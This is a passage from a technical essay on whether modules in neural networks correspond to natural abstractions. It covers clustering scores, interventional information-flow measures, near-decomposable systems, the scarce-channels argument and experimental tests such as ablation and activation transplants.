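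Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups. If the connections were spread evenly over 12 equal groups, 11/12 of each group's connections would leave it and the n-cut would be 11. Their untrained networks with four hidden layers had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, and training usually lowered the n-cut. A few large weights can produce clusters by accident, so they also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers had clearer clusters than 99 out of 100 of their shuffled copies.

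They suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently, and they tested this with pictures of two digits side by side. Some networks had to add two unrelated digits and report the last digit of the sum, which they could do by processing the halves separately. Other networks saw the same digit in both halves. The networks that had to add were more clearly clustered relative to their shuffled copies, as predicted, but their n-cut was no lower than that of the other networks. This is weak evidence that clusters in the weights reflect separate computations.

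### What the weights leave out

The 2022 team thought that both scores measured the wrong thing, because the same weights can support different computations. A neuron usually adds a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, and the graph of Filan and colleagues omits biases. Consider a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1 and each with weight 1, that replaces negative sums with zero. With a bias of 0, it adds its inputs. With a bias of −1, it is on only when both inputs are on, and with a bias of −2, it is never on. The graph is the same in all three cases. Filan and colleagues removed neurons that had lost all their connections, but a neuron that is always off because of its bias would stay in the graph with its weights unchanged.

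Connections can also cancel. If a neuron sends its value along two routes, and a later neuron adds one copy and subtracts the other, the value has no effect on the later neuron, yet the graph shows two strong paths. Weights can also change while the computation stays the same. If a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, multiplying its bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged. The edges into the neuron are now ten times as strong and the edges out of it a tenth as strong, which can change which groups look best.

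Training networks to form clusters doesn't seem to make them more specialised by task. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues added a training penalty that encouraged non-interacting clusters. The networks formed smaller circuits but were no more specialised.

### Sharing information without exchanging it

Defining modules by communication instead of wiring requires a count of the bits that one part of a network, B, sends to another part, C. Mutual information looks like the natural choice, since anyone can estimate it by recording the activations of B and C on the training data. (Activations vary continuously, so the team sorts them into perhaps ten ranges first.)

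Mutual information can make a perfectly modular network look entangled when B and C have a common source. The team imagines a network that reports the number of ducks and the number of shadows in a picture, using two tracks with no connection between them. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts vary together. If half of the pictures contain one duck and the rest contain none, and a shadow appears in 90% of the pictures with a duck and 10% of the others, then the tracks have 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of mutual information, although neither sends anything to the other.

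More careful analysis of the same recordings cannot solve the problem in general. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two processes that alternate between 0 and 1 and always hold opposite values. In one version, each process copies the other's last value. In another, each inverts its own last value and ignores the other process. Both versions produce identical recordings, but a bit passes in each direction at every step in the first and no information passes in the second.

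An obvious correction is to subtract whatever B and C both share with the network's input, A. The usual measure of what three variables have in common is

I(A;B;C) = I(B;C) − I(B;C|A),

so subtracting it from I(B;C) leaves I(B;C|A), the information that B and C share once A is known. In an ordinary trained network, the input determines every activation. Once A is known there is no uncertainty left about B or C, and I(B;C|A) is zero for any two parts of any such network. The correction removes genuine messages along with the spurious overlap.

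For example, let A be the number 345,789. B divides it by three to get 115,263, and C adds B's result to A to get 461,052. C uses B's result, but the corrected measure gives zero because A determines that result. The team compares this to a conversation. Christine factorises 659,011,734,457 and tells Bob that its prime factors are 31, 53 and 401,102,699. If Bob already has the original number, her message contains no information in Shannon's sense, because only one answer was possible. But unless Bob does the factorisation himself, he has learned something from her. Usable information, which counts only what a limited predictor can extract, would count Christine's answer as helpful, but it would not show whether Bob got the answer from her or worked it out himself.

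### Changing the message

The team's solution was to interfere with B. One first runs the network on all the training data and records how often B takes each value. Then one runs it again, but sets B each time to a value drawn at random from that same distribution, whatever the input is, and watches how C responds. The proposed measure is

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(b)) / P(c) ],

where do(b) is the standard notation for setting B to b by intervention. Apart from this, the formula is the one for mutual information. If Christine reads out random factors and Bob writes down whatever she says, his notes will follow her message and not the original number, which shows that he was listening.

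The team said it was least certain about how to choose the values of B. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) made all values of B equally likely. The choice can make a large difference. If C copies a neuron that is on for 10% of inputs, the team's method gives 0.469 bits, which is what the link carries in normal use. The uniform distribution gives 1 bit, which is what the link could carry. The lower figure seems more relevant for finding modules, because two parts that usually exchange little information are fairly separate even if the link between them could carry more.

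### Three small circuits

The team gave no proof for the measure and had checked it only on a simple coin-toss example. Three circuits with one-bit signals show where it works and fails. In each, A is a fair coin toss and B is a copy of A.

In the relay, C copies B, so setting B to 0 or 1 sets C to the same value, and the measure gives 1 bit. In the fork, C copies A directly, so setting B has no effect on C, and the measure gives 0 bits. Both results are correct. Ordinary mutual information cannot distinguish the two circuits, because A, B and C are always equal in both.

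In the third circuit, C is A XOR B, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. In normal runs B equals A, so C is always 0. When an experimenter sets B at random, A is still a coin toss, so C is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whichever value B has. The result then depends on what P(c) means in the formula. If P(c) is the distribution of C in the intervention runs, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the measure is 0 bits. If P(c) is the distribution in normal runs, P(C = 1) is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the measure is infinite. Neither answer is acceptable, because C depends on B as strongly as a bit can, since flipping B while A stays the same always flips C.

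The measure fails here because it averages over A before it looks for the effect of B. When A is 0, C equals B, and when A is 1, C is the opposite of B. Mixed together, the two cases look like noise. The remedy is to calculate the effect separately for each input and average afterwards:

I(B→C|A) = Σ P(a) P(b) P(c|a,do(b)) log₂ [ P(c|a,do(b)) / Σ P(b′) P(c|a,do(b′)) ],

where the inner sum runs over all values b′ that B can take. In an image classifier, this means keeping the picture fixed, pasting in B's activations from other pictures, and recording what C does. The XOR circuit now gets 1 bit for each value of A, and so 1 bit on average. The relay still gets 1 bit and the fork 0. The repaired measure also handles the earlier examples. Pasting a different duck count into the duck track leaves the shadow track as it was, so they exchange 0 bits, while changing B's third of the number changes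 C's sum every time.

### Earlier measures of causal flow

If P(c) comes from the intervention runs, the team's formula is identical to the "information flow" that Ay and Polani defined sixteen years earlier. Ay and Polani compare measuring this flow to tracing a river's water by adding a dye that does not occur there naturally and looking for it downstream. Randomly chosen values serve as the dye because nothing else in the system correlates with them.

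Ay and Polani also have a version that holds another variable fixed. It differs from the repaired measure only in the distribution from which it draws B. Their formula uses P(b|do(a)), the distribution B has once A is set to a value, while the repaired measure uses P(b). In all three circuits B copies A, so setting A leaves B with only one possible value, and the flow is 0 bits even in the relay.

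Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object that this makes the answer depend on facts about B unrelated to its link to C. If A copied B in the XOR circuit, instead of B copying A, the gate would work the same way and every recorded value would be the same, but the flow from B to C with A held fixed would rise from 0 to 1 bit. They argue that the strength of a link should depend only on how the receiver responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.

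Their own measure treats the link as a wire. They cut it, feed the loose end with random values drawn from B's usual distribution, and compare how the system behaves before and after. One of their examples is a vaccine that people can choose to take. Cutting the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it means giving the same number of doses to people at random. For a single link from B to C, where C's only other direct cause is A, the strength is

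S(B→C) = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂ [ P(c|a,b) / Σ P(b′) P(c|a,b′) ].

In the XOR circuit, C is always 0 while the wire is intact but only half the time after the cut, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The table compares the measures in bits.

| Circuit | Mutual information in normal runs | B set at random | B set at random for each value of A | A set first, B drawn from what is left | Wire from B to C cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
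| Relay: C copies B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork: C copies A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A XOR B | 0 | 0 or infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The repaired measure and cutting the wire give the same results on these circuits, but they can differ on others. Suppose A is on 10% of the time, B copies A, and C is on only when both are on. The repaired measure gives 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits, because B can affect C only when A is on, and B's random values are fairly predictable, since they are usually off. Cutting the wire gives 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 0.33 bits, because C used to come on every time A did and now does so only a tenth of the time. The first figure measures how much C reveals about a random message from B, and the second measures how much C's behavior changes without the real message. The second is probably closer to what an experimenter wants to know when testing whether damage to one module would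 impair another.

Neither figure shows where the information came from. In the relay, the link from B to C gets a full bit although B only passes on the coin toss. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that link strength, as Janzing and colleagues define it, should therefore not be read as the sender's own contribution. A part of a network that merely forwards signals could look like an important source.

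A more serious worry is that these measures depend on situations that never arise in use. B always equals A in the XOR circuit, so all the evidence that C depends on B comes from combinations that the circuit never produces by itself. Ay and Polani give an example in which two senders always have the same value. If the receiver copies the first sender, the flow from that sender, with the second held fixed, is 1 bit. If the receiver would instead pick a value at random whenever the senders disagreed, the flow is only 0.31 bits, even though they never disagree. In a network, pasting the activations for a dog into the processing of a teapot may produce a response that training never shaped. Any intervention can create such situations, but intervention is hard to avoid because observing normal runs is not enough to distinguish the relay from the fork. Experimenters can reduce the problem by pasting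 in activations from similar pictures, but they then measure only the information that distinguishes similar pictures.

### From links to modules

Knowing the strength of each link is not enough to find modules, because the strength of a set of links can differ from the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose B contains three neurons that all carry the same bit, and C outputs the majority of the three values it receives. Cutting a link replaces its signal with a random bit. Cutting any one link doesn't change C, because the other two still form a majority, so each link has a strength of 0 bits. Cutting all three makes C random, so together they have a strength of 1 bit. Anyone who measured the links one at a time would conclude that B and C were separate modules. Janzing and colleagues allow for such cases by defining the strength of a whole set of links at once.

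The team therefore proposed to measure the exchange between whole groups. One divides the network into two parts in every possible way and measures how much information the parts exchange under intervention. The division with the smallest exchange gives the two modules, and the score for the network is

modularity = average exchange over all divisions / smallest exchange.

The two triangles illustrate this if we pretend that every edge carries 1 bit and that the bits add up. There are ten ways to divide six nodes into two groups of three. Separating the triangles cuts 1 edge, and the average division cuts 4.2, so the ratio is 4.2. If every node were connected to every other, each of the ten divisions would cut 9 edges and the ratio would be 1, the lowest possible value.

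The example is limited to equal halves, and the proposal needs some rule like this to exclude trivial modules. A neuron that is always off exchanges nothing with the rest of the network, so if it could count as a module, any network with one dead neuron would be infinitely modular. Filan and colleagues had a similar problem when some of their networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected. They retrained those networks until the problem went away. The team behind the proposal suggested giving less weight to lopsided divisions but did not say how much less. It also left open how many modules to look for, and how to count the exchange when two modules extend over several layers and send information both ways.

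Checking every division would also take too much computation, since a layer of only 64 neurons can be divided into two parts in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways. The team proposed estimating the average from a random sample of divisions and looking for the minimum with a search algorithm. For most of its steps, the search would use a quantity that is easier to compute, perhaps even the old wiring scores. Whether it would find the right division depends on how closely the easier score follows the harder one.

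### Neurons or subspaces

All these scores depend on what we count as the smallest parts. In the earlier example, both neurons in a layer mix dog-likeness with brightness. If one neuron in the next layer recovers dog-likeness and another recovers brightness, each needs input from both neurons in the first layer, so the graph has four edges of equal strength and no division scores above Q = 0. If we instead use the directions for dog-likeness and brightness as the first layer's nodes, the network and its outputs stay the same, but the graph has two separate edges and its best division scores Q = 1/2.

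Interventions have the same problem. Pasting in a new value for one neuron changes dog-likeness and brightness together, while pasting along the dog-likeness direction changes only the first. This is the case for subspaces, though the team called its thinking about them "in its infancy". The difficulty is that a layer has infinitely many sets of directions, and a search through all of them may find one with a high score by luck. A fair test would run the same search on untrained or shuffled networks. (Some later work divides the weights instead of the activations, a method called parameter decomposition.)

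Single neurons can reasonably be grouped either by what drives them or by what they affect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) draw this distinction in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that were right at least 80% of the time. For every pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated four measures: how similarly the two responded across different pictures, how similarly they responded to small changes in the same picture, how similarly they influenced the output, and how far the effect of one on the network's error depended on the other. Each measure had two variants, and for each of the resulting eight they searched for the groups with the highest Q.

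Measures based on what drives the neurons mostly agreed with each other about the groups, and so did measures based on what the neurons affect, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. Much of the disagreement was already present in networks with random weights, and training reduced it only slightly.

In a network that recognises dogs, for example, a neuron for snouts and a neuron for floppy ears could respond to different things but push the output in the same direction. Grouping neurons by their effects would put these two together, but grouping them by their causes might not. An abstraction involves both, because what it summarises depends on what drives the neurons, and what it has to keep depends on how later layers use them. The interface version of the conjecture particularly needs evidence about effects, because later layers may not treat the output of neurons that respond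 alike as one signal.

Their experiment also shows that a network can have a high Q without a division of labour, even when Q is calculated from activations. They expected dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it raised Q more than anything else they tried, because it made neurons within a group near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues say this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module, and suggest that it may explain why Filan and colleagues found clearer clusters in the weights of networks trained with dropout. They also say it is not obvious that recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution. If it doesn't, the two ways of grouping neurons might agree better in a network whose task does divide into parts.

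## Why would modules and abstractions go together?

The measures of exchanged information can divide a network into parts without showing what the parts represent. The theory of natural latents identifies the variables that summarise the world, but not where a network stores them or whether it stores them separately.

### From variables to mechanisms

Wentworth and Lorell showed under what conditions one agent's latent determines another's, but their theorems don't cover how either agent stores its latent. Suppose one network keeps the temperature of a gas in a single neuron, while another spreads it over a hundred neurons that also carry other quantities. The activations determine the temperature in both networks, so the theorems apply to both in the same way, although only the first network has a separate part for temperature. A third network might work like a lookup table that maps each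 observation directly to a forecast, with no intermediate step identifiable as temperature.

Condensation is closer to a claim about storage. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the theory to a library with a card catalogue, which lists the books a reader needs in a given situation. A system penalized for every bit it read would have a reason to store its concepts separately. But an ordinary network computes all of its neurons for every input, so it does the same amount of computation whether or not it needs a particular concept.

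Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents is an intuition, but part of it follows from their Theorem 1. Suppose one part of a network sees X₁ and sends a message M to another part, which has to predict X₂. The prediction is as good as possible only if M contains everything in X₁ that bears on X₂, and in that case M mediates between them. If there is an exact natural latent Λ, then M determines it, so

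H(M) = H(Λ) + H(M|Λ).

The message is shortest when the last term is zero, and M and Λ then determine each other. A channel with just enough capacity for the best possible prediction therefore has to carry the natural latent. (If there is no natural latent, the message may be less interesting. A noisy sensor that has to help predict another sensor's reading can do no better than send its own reading, errors included.)

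This argument assumes that the network already has two parts with a narrow channel between them. It is incomplete without a reason to expect such channels.

### Nearly separate systems

One reason comes from economics, where an industry's prices and quantities usually depend on each other much more than on those of other industries. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed that if a system's variables fall into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them, one can represent the system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

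Four water tanks in two pairs show how this works. At each step, the water within each pair mixes completely, and 1% of each pair's water crosses to the other pair. All 8 units of water start in tank 1.

| Step | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Difference between pair totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.84 |
| 10 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 6.54 |
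| 100 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.06 |

The difference between tanks 1 and 2 vanishes in one step. If A and B are the totals of the two pairs, the next totals are

A′ = 0.99A + 0.01B and B′ = 0.01A + 0.99B,

so A′ − B′ = 0.98(A − B). The difference between the pairs shrinks by only 2% a step and takes about 34 steps to halve. Someone who wants to predict the second pair needs to know the first pair's total, but not how the water is divided between its tanks.

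The total amount in the first pair of tanks is an abstraction at an interface, because it is the only thing about that pair that matters to the second pair. If an engineer replaced the first two tanks with one large tank holding the same amount, the second pair would fill exactly as before. The module here is the two tanks and the pipes that mix them, and the abstraction is their total. The two go together but are different things, which favours the interface version of the conjecture over the identity version.

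Slow exchange also produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell consider a random process in which, over some period, one component of the state hardly ever changes and another becomes thoroughly scrambled. They expect the lasting component to be an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period. In the tanks, suppose a molecule is equally likely to start in any of the four. Once we know which pair it started in, knowing the exact tank doesn't help us predict where it will be one step later, so the starting pair mediates exactly between the two positions. We can also determine the starting pair from the starting tank, and almost determine it from the tank one step later, with 0.08 bits of uncertainty left out of 1 bit. That uncertainty grows to 0.44 bits after 10 steps and 0.99 bits after 100, so the starting pair is nearly a natural latent over a few steps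 but not over a hundred.

Weak links alone would not make a pair's total a sufficient summary of its effect on the other pair. Suppose that partner tanks swap their contents at every step instead of mixing them. The only pipe between the pairs joins tanks 2 and 3, and at each step 1% of the water in each of those tanks moves to the other. The link is still weak, but the first pair's total no longer predicts the next transfer. If the pair holds 8 units, 0.08 units cross when the water is all in tank 2, and nothing crosses when it is all in tank 1. In the original example, the total was sufficient because mixing removed differences between the tanks in a pair before they could affect anything outside it. Courtois (1975) likewise found, in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, that the accuracy of Ando and Simon's approximation depends both on how strongly the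 groups are coupled and on properties of the groups themselves.

Good summaries can also exist without modules. If half of each pair's water crossed to the other pair at every step, the current pair totals would still predict the next ones exactly. But each tank would exchange as much water with the tanks of the other pair as with its partner, so the pairs would not be modules. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues explain that whether a system divides into modules is in principle independent of whether a few summary variables can describe it. They asked when evolving populations behave like the nearly separate pairs of tanks, settling quickly around a local optimum and moving slowly between optima. Many populations do if mutations change one position in the genome at a time and are rare enough, but near-separation is hard to achieve when genes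 recombine. Near-separation therefore depends on the process that changes the system's state, so we cannot assume it for every system that has groups.

This argument is difficult to apply to neural networks because it relies on the tanks having time to settle. An ordinary feedforward network processes each input once, layer by layer, so the details inside a group of neurons don't fade over many steps. A layer can discard them in a single step, but only if its weights happen to do so, and the theory doesn't explain why training would produce such weights. Recurrent networks and brains have more time to settle, so they are probably closer to the systems Ando and Simon had in mind.

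### Interfaces in the environment

The 2022 team looked for a reason in the network's environment. It claimed that natural abstractions are the interfaces between parts of the environment that can change separately, such as temperature and terrain. If the climate cools but the ground stays the same, an animal needs to adapt its heat regulation but not its legs, so it benefits from having separate systems for the two.

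The claim fits the tanks well, because many changes inside the first pair make no difference to the second as long as the total stays the same. But some natural latents are common causes of the things they summarise, rather than interfaces between them. For example, the bias of a coin is an approximate natural latent over two batches of flips, although the batches never affect each other. One could defend the claim by counting the coin as a third part of the environment and its bias as the interface from the coin to each batch. The network would then have to represent a part of the world that it never observes directly, which is harder than dividing up its inputs.

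It is also hard to define "can change separately" without mentioning networks. The team called a change from one task to another modular if there are two networks, each good at one of the tasks, whose parameters differ only in a single submodule. This definition uses modules in networks to identify modules in the environment, so it can't provide independent evidence that the two match. It is also too easy to satisfy. A reader pointed out, and the team accepted, that 10% of a network's parameters are often enough for a task. A change between any two tasks would then count as modular, because the two networks could differ only in the 10% they use and share the unused 90%.

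The abstractions people already know may also be a biased sample. Simon later left open whether people understand the world because it is nearly separable, or whether it only appears that way because they fail to notice the parts that aren't. If the second explanation is even partly right, a list of familiar abstractions such as temperature and terrain overstates how much of the environment is separable. A network trained on raw data might learn regularities that people have missed because those regularities don't fit any of the familiar divisions.

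Even if the environment has clean interfaces, a network may handle several of its parts with one entangled mechanism. The existence of a modular solution does not mean that training will find it, as the team recognised. Biologists have a similar problem. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, note that modules can change with little disturbance to one another, but they also report that the best solution is often not modular and that there is no consensus on why modularity evolves. (Changing goals and costs on connections are among the proposed explanations.)

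### The scarce-channels argument

A third argument concerns how hard it is to move information inside the network. *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (Wentworth, 2023) compares two nineteenth-century settings. In the first, twelve family members share a home of 500 square feet. Everyone knows what everyone else is doing and privacy takes effort, so modules are scarce. In the second, a few hundred fur trappers are spread over half of Montana. Channels are scarce there, because the trappers are isolated by default and it takes effort to get news to anyone.

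Wentworth hypothesizes that brains and neural networks start out like the trappers. He suggests that a network with random weights throws away nearly all the information it receives, which he calls plausible but doesn't try to defend in detail. He then describes what training would do to such a network.

To build a channel from one end of the network to the other, training has to adjust every piece along the way so that it passes on the right information. The optimisation required should therefore grow roughly with the length of the channel. Long channels will not form by accident, and those that do form will carry only the minimum information needed to improve performance.

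A channel between two points in the network improves performance only if the corresponding parts of the environment have mutual information. Suppose a network has to fill in missing patches of photographs of bicycles. A patch of the frame near the left edge shows many scratches and reflections, but it mainly shares the colour of the paint with a patch near the right edge. If bicycles come in eight equally likely colours, the useful message from left to right is 3 bits long. On Wentworth's account of abstraction as information at a distance, whatever distant parts of the environment share passes through natural abstractions. Long channels inside the network should therefore carry natural abstractions and little else.

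Any information that travels far inside the network should match an abstraction in the environment, but the network may not represent every abstraction in the environment.

If the argument works, pressure to limit communication explains both halves of the conjecture, because it leaves most parts of the network separate and keeps the messages between them short. This is a good argument for the shared-cause version. It also fits the interface version, since the abstractions are in the messages. It doesn't support the identity version, because it doesn't constrain what happens inside a module.

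### Does a random network throw information away?

Erik Jenner challenged the starting assumption in the comments on Wentworth's post. If a network has random weights, layers of equal width and a reversible activation function such as tanh, its weight matrices are square and almost certainly invertible. Each layer's input can then be worked out exactly from its output, and so can the whole network's. For example, a layer that turns the inputs x and y into 2x + y and x + y (before the activation function) turns 3 and 5 into 11 and 8. Subtracting 8 from 11 recovers x, and subtracting 11 from twice 8 recovers y. The network's output therefore has as much mutual information with the input as possible, even if it looks scrambled.

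Jenner acknowledged that real networks often have layers smaller than their input, but in that case information is lost because of the layer sizes, not the random weights. He thought that a random network doesn't pass information around in an easily *usable* way, and that mutual information was the wrong measure. Wentworth replied that this was probably correct, at least on the simplest view of networks. He suggested that mutual information might still work if one treated the weights as unknown, since an observer who doesn't know the weights can't undo the scrambling, though this approach might not be computationally tractable.

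The concession weakens the argument without refuting it. If two parts of the environment are independent, no predictor can use one to predict the other, so there is still no training pressure to build a channel between them. The concession is a bigger problem for the claim that a channel will carry only the smallest sufficient summary. That claim relied on Shannon information, and by that measure every channel in Jenner's network starts full. Training would have to make the useful information readable, but there would be no obvious pressure to remove the rest.

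Another commenter, MadHatter, predicted that transformers, the type of network used for language models such as GPT-2, start out with scarce modules instead of scarce channels, because many small random weights would spread a little information everywhere. To test this, MadHatter compared the residual stream of a random network the size of GPT-2 small with that of the trained GPT-2, which stood in for knowledge of the environment. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads and adds to. The estimated mutual information fell from 142 before the first layer to 98 after the last (MadHatter gave no units). The estimates should have been close to zero if the random network had discarded nearly everything. They may have been too high, because they fell as MadHatter used more data, although they seemed to level off above zero.

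Wentworth said the more important question was how the activations vary together. If a few directions accounted for nearly all of the shared variation, a few main channels would reach almost everywhere, and the neurons would otherwise be roughly independent. If many directions mattered about equally, and the network did not split into separate blocks, modules would be scarce. MadHatter found a few dominant directions but disputed this interpretation, arguing that every possible channel could be open even if the messages tended to point in similar directions.

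MadHatter then measured how the end of the residual stream responded to small changes at its beginning, which is closer to a test by intervention. Many directions had almost no effect, contrary to MadHatter's prediction, but many others had effects not far below the largest. This result does not clearly support either view, and it is weak evidence because it came from only two pairs of positions in a text, one with the same word at both ends and one with words two places apart. The design of a transformer also gives a reason to doubt that information within a single position passes through only a few channels, since the original input stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it.

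The two also disagreed about what a channel is. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a random network already contains small subnetworks close to a good solution, and that training mostly clears away the rest. MadHatter took this to mean that useful channels are present from the start. Wentworth answered that these subnetworks are subcircuits, which are "very different beasts from information channels". MadHatter asked what an information channel was, if not a subcircuit, but got no answer. The argument needs a definition because it starts from how hard it is to adjust pieces of a mechanism and draws a conclusion about the content of a message.

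If modules are scarce at the start, a different version of the conjecture, closer to the identity version, may gain support. Wentworth said that in such a network it would be hard to build a part that does the same thing in many settings, so training would build one only if something similar kept happening in different contexts. The environment's recurring patterns would then correspond to the reusable parts themselves, not to the messages between them. Wentworth gave only a brief sketch of this version.

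### Unwanted channels and short distances

Wentworth himself raised a further difficulty. A network's parameters may be connected so that strengthening a useful channel also strengthens a useless one. For example, evolution might favour neurons because an animal needs to send one particular signal, and the neurons might then carry a lot of other information too. In a worse case, some process inside the system could detect which channel training was strengthening and attach itself to it. The useless channels would carry information over long distances without matching anything useful in the environment.

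He proposed to measure how the intended channel's strength changes with that of the unintended one, but did not know how to turn this into a precise test. If the relationship is negative, training that strengthens the intended channel should not favour the unintended one. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought the problem would be rare wherever the argument applied, because a network that passes on little information by default should also give unintended channels few opportunities to strengthen alongside intended ones. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend even more on the assumption that Jenner challenged.

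Bushnaq's main doubt was that the argument is most interesting when two points are far apart in both the environment and the network, but most networks connect to the environment at very few places. In an ordinary network, training can make a first-layer neuron combine any two inputs by changing just two weights, so the whole input layer amounts to a single point of contact, and the output is the only other one. Bushnaq believed that brains, too, have few nerves connecting them to the outside compared with their internal connections.

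The argument predicts much less for a network with only two points of contact, its input and its output. The channel between them should carry whatever the input shares with the correct answer. For a network that sorts photographs into dogs and cars, that could be a single bit that restates the training labels, which is no evidence that the network has found the natural divisions of the world. A transformer language model reads and predicts a word at every position, but this may not give it more points of contact. It can connect two distant words directly, so words far apart in the text need not be far apart in the network.

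Bushnaq named convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, as the one prominent exception. Each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it. If every patch is three neurons wide and all layers have the same size, no neuron can combine information from two pixels 100 places apart before the fiftieth layer. Many real networks shrink the image along the way, so this can happen sooner. The clearest prediction of the scarce-channels argument is therefore about convolutional networks that generate images. Information that travels between distant parts of the picture should consist of properties they share, such as the colour of a bicycle, while information about scratches and reflections should stay local.

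## What evidence would support or refute a correspondence?

The scarce-channels argument predicts what should travel between distant parts of a network. Testing the conjecture as a whole is harder, because its identity, interface and shared-cause versions often predict the same results. The table compares what each version implies for five possible observations.

| Observation | Identity version | Interface version | Shared-cause version |
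|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part destroys one abstraction and spares the others | Required | Expected, since removing a part also removes its message | Expected often, with exceptions |
| The channel between two parts carries the abstraction and little else | No prediction | Required | Likely if scarce communication is the common cause |
| Modules and abstractions appear together across training runs | Each abstraction needs its own module in every run | Expected wherever modules communicate | Required as a tendency |
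| Imposing modules on a network, with no other change, also gives it abstractions | Expected | Expected if this narrows the channels | Not expected |
| A network uses an abstraction reliably, but no separable part corresponds to it | Strong evidence against | No problem if the abstraction passes between separable parts | No problem if such cases are rare |

Experimenters most often look for a part whose removal destroys a single abstraction, but this does little to distinguish between the versions of the correspondence. If a group of neurons computes "dog head" and passes it on, removing the group removes the abstraction, whether the abstraction is the group itself or the message it sends. Imposing modules on a network is more informative about the shared-cause version. If limited wiring makes networks both modular and abstract, there is no reason to expect that creating modules by some other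 means will also produce abstractions.

An abstraction without a separable part would be the clearest evidence against the identity version, but it is hard to establish because failing to find such a part doesn't prove that none exists. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, a search over groups of neurons did not separate two unrelated tasks, but a search over subspaces did. Widening the search makes a negative result more convincing, though it also weakens a positive one.

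### Selective damage

To test a part by damage, an experimenter measures how well the intact network performs two functions, sets the part's activations to zero, and measures again. The score that Saha and colleagues used is

max(0, smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop),

where a selective drop is the loss of accuracy on the function that the damage should impair, and a collateral drop is the loss on the other function. Suppose removing part A costs 40 percentage points on function 1 and 5 on function 2, while removing part B costs 30 points on function 2 and 10 on function 1. The score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

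A high score shows that the two functions depend on separable parts, as the identity version requires, but not that either part holds an abstraction. A network that can no longer label dogs may have lost the concept, or only the link from the concept to the label, so the experimenter should also test the network on other tasks that use the concept.

A low score counts against separate parts, unless one concept contains the other. A network that still recognises poodles still has the information that a dog is present, so no damage could remove "dog" and spare "poodle". Saha and colleagues deliberately tested a case like this. They tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category, and failed because the exact content determines the category. For nested concepts, the identity version can predict at most a dissociation in one direction.

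### Transplants

A transplant test replaces a part's activations with those from another input, as the repaired measure of exchanged information does, and checks whether the output changes in the right way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied it to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm first records the order of the names, then answers A if the order is A, B, B and B if it is A, B, A.

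To test whether a network has a variable for the order, the experimenter runs it on a second sentence with the other order, copies the activations that are thought to hold the variable into the first run, and lets that run finish. If they do hold it, the network should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of such trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

A high score is evidence that the copied activations carry the order and that later layers use it. The interface version also requires the channel to carry little else. To check this, the experimenter can transplant the whole message from a sentence with the same order but different names and objects. If the answer changes, the message contains more than the abstraction. A low score is harder to interpret because the activations may not hold the variable, or the network may have other copies that override the transplanted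 one, as in the earlier circuit that took the majority of three signals.

### Mediation and redundancy in activations

An experimenter can test the two conditions for a natural latent from recordings alone. The experimenter picks a concept, such as whether a picture contains a dog, records the activations of two parts of the network over many pictures, and checks whether the concept mediates between the parts and whether each part alone reveals the concept.

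If both parts of the idealised dog detector distinguish between no dog, a dog facing left and a dog facing right, each part reveals whether there is a dog, so redundancy holds. But half the pictures contain a dog, and in those the parts also share 1 bit about its direction, so the mediation error is 0.5 bits. If the second part instead registers only whether there is a dog, the error is zero, and "dog" is exactly the information the two parts share.

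The interface version predicts this for a sender and a receiver. But two unconnected parts can also share information because they receive the same picture, as with the ducks and shadows, so a positive result needs a transplant to confirm that one part passes information to the other. If mediation fails, the parts share information beyond the concept, and if redundancy fails, at least one part lacks some of the information that defines the concept.

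Recordings can also contain information that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a signal. They found the single direction in each network's activations that best predicted motion, and another for colour. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion and 76% of the variation in colour, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%.

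### Agreement across training runs

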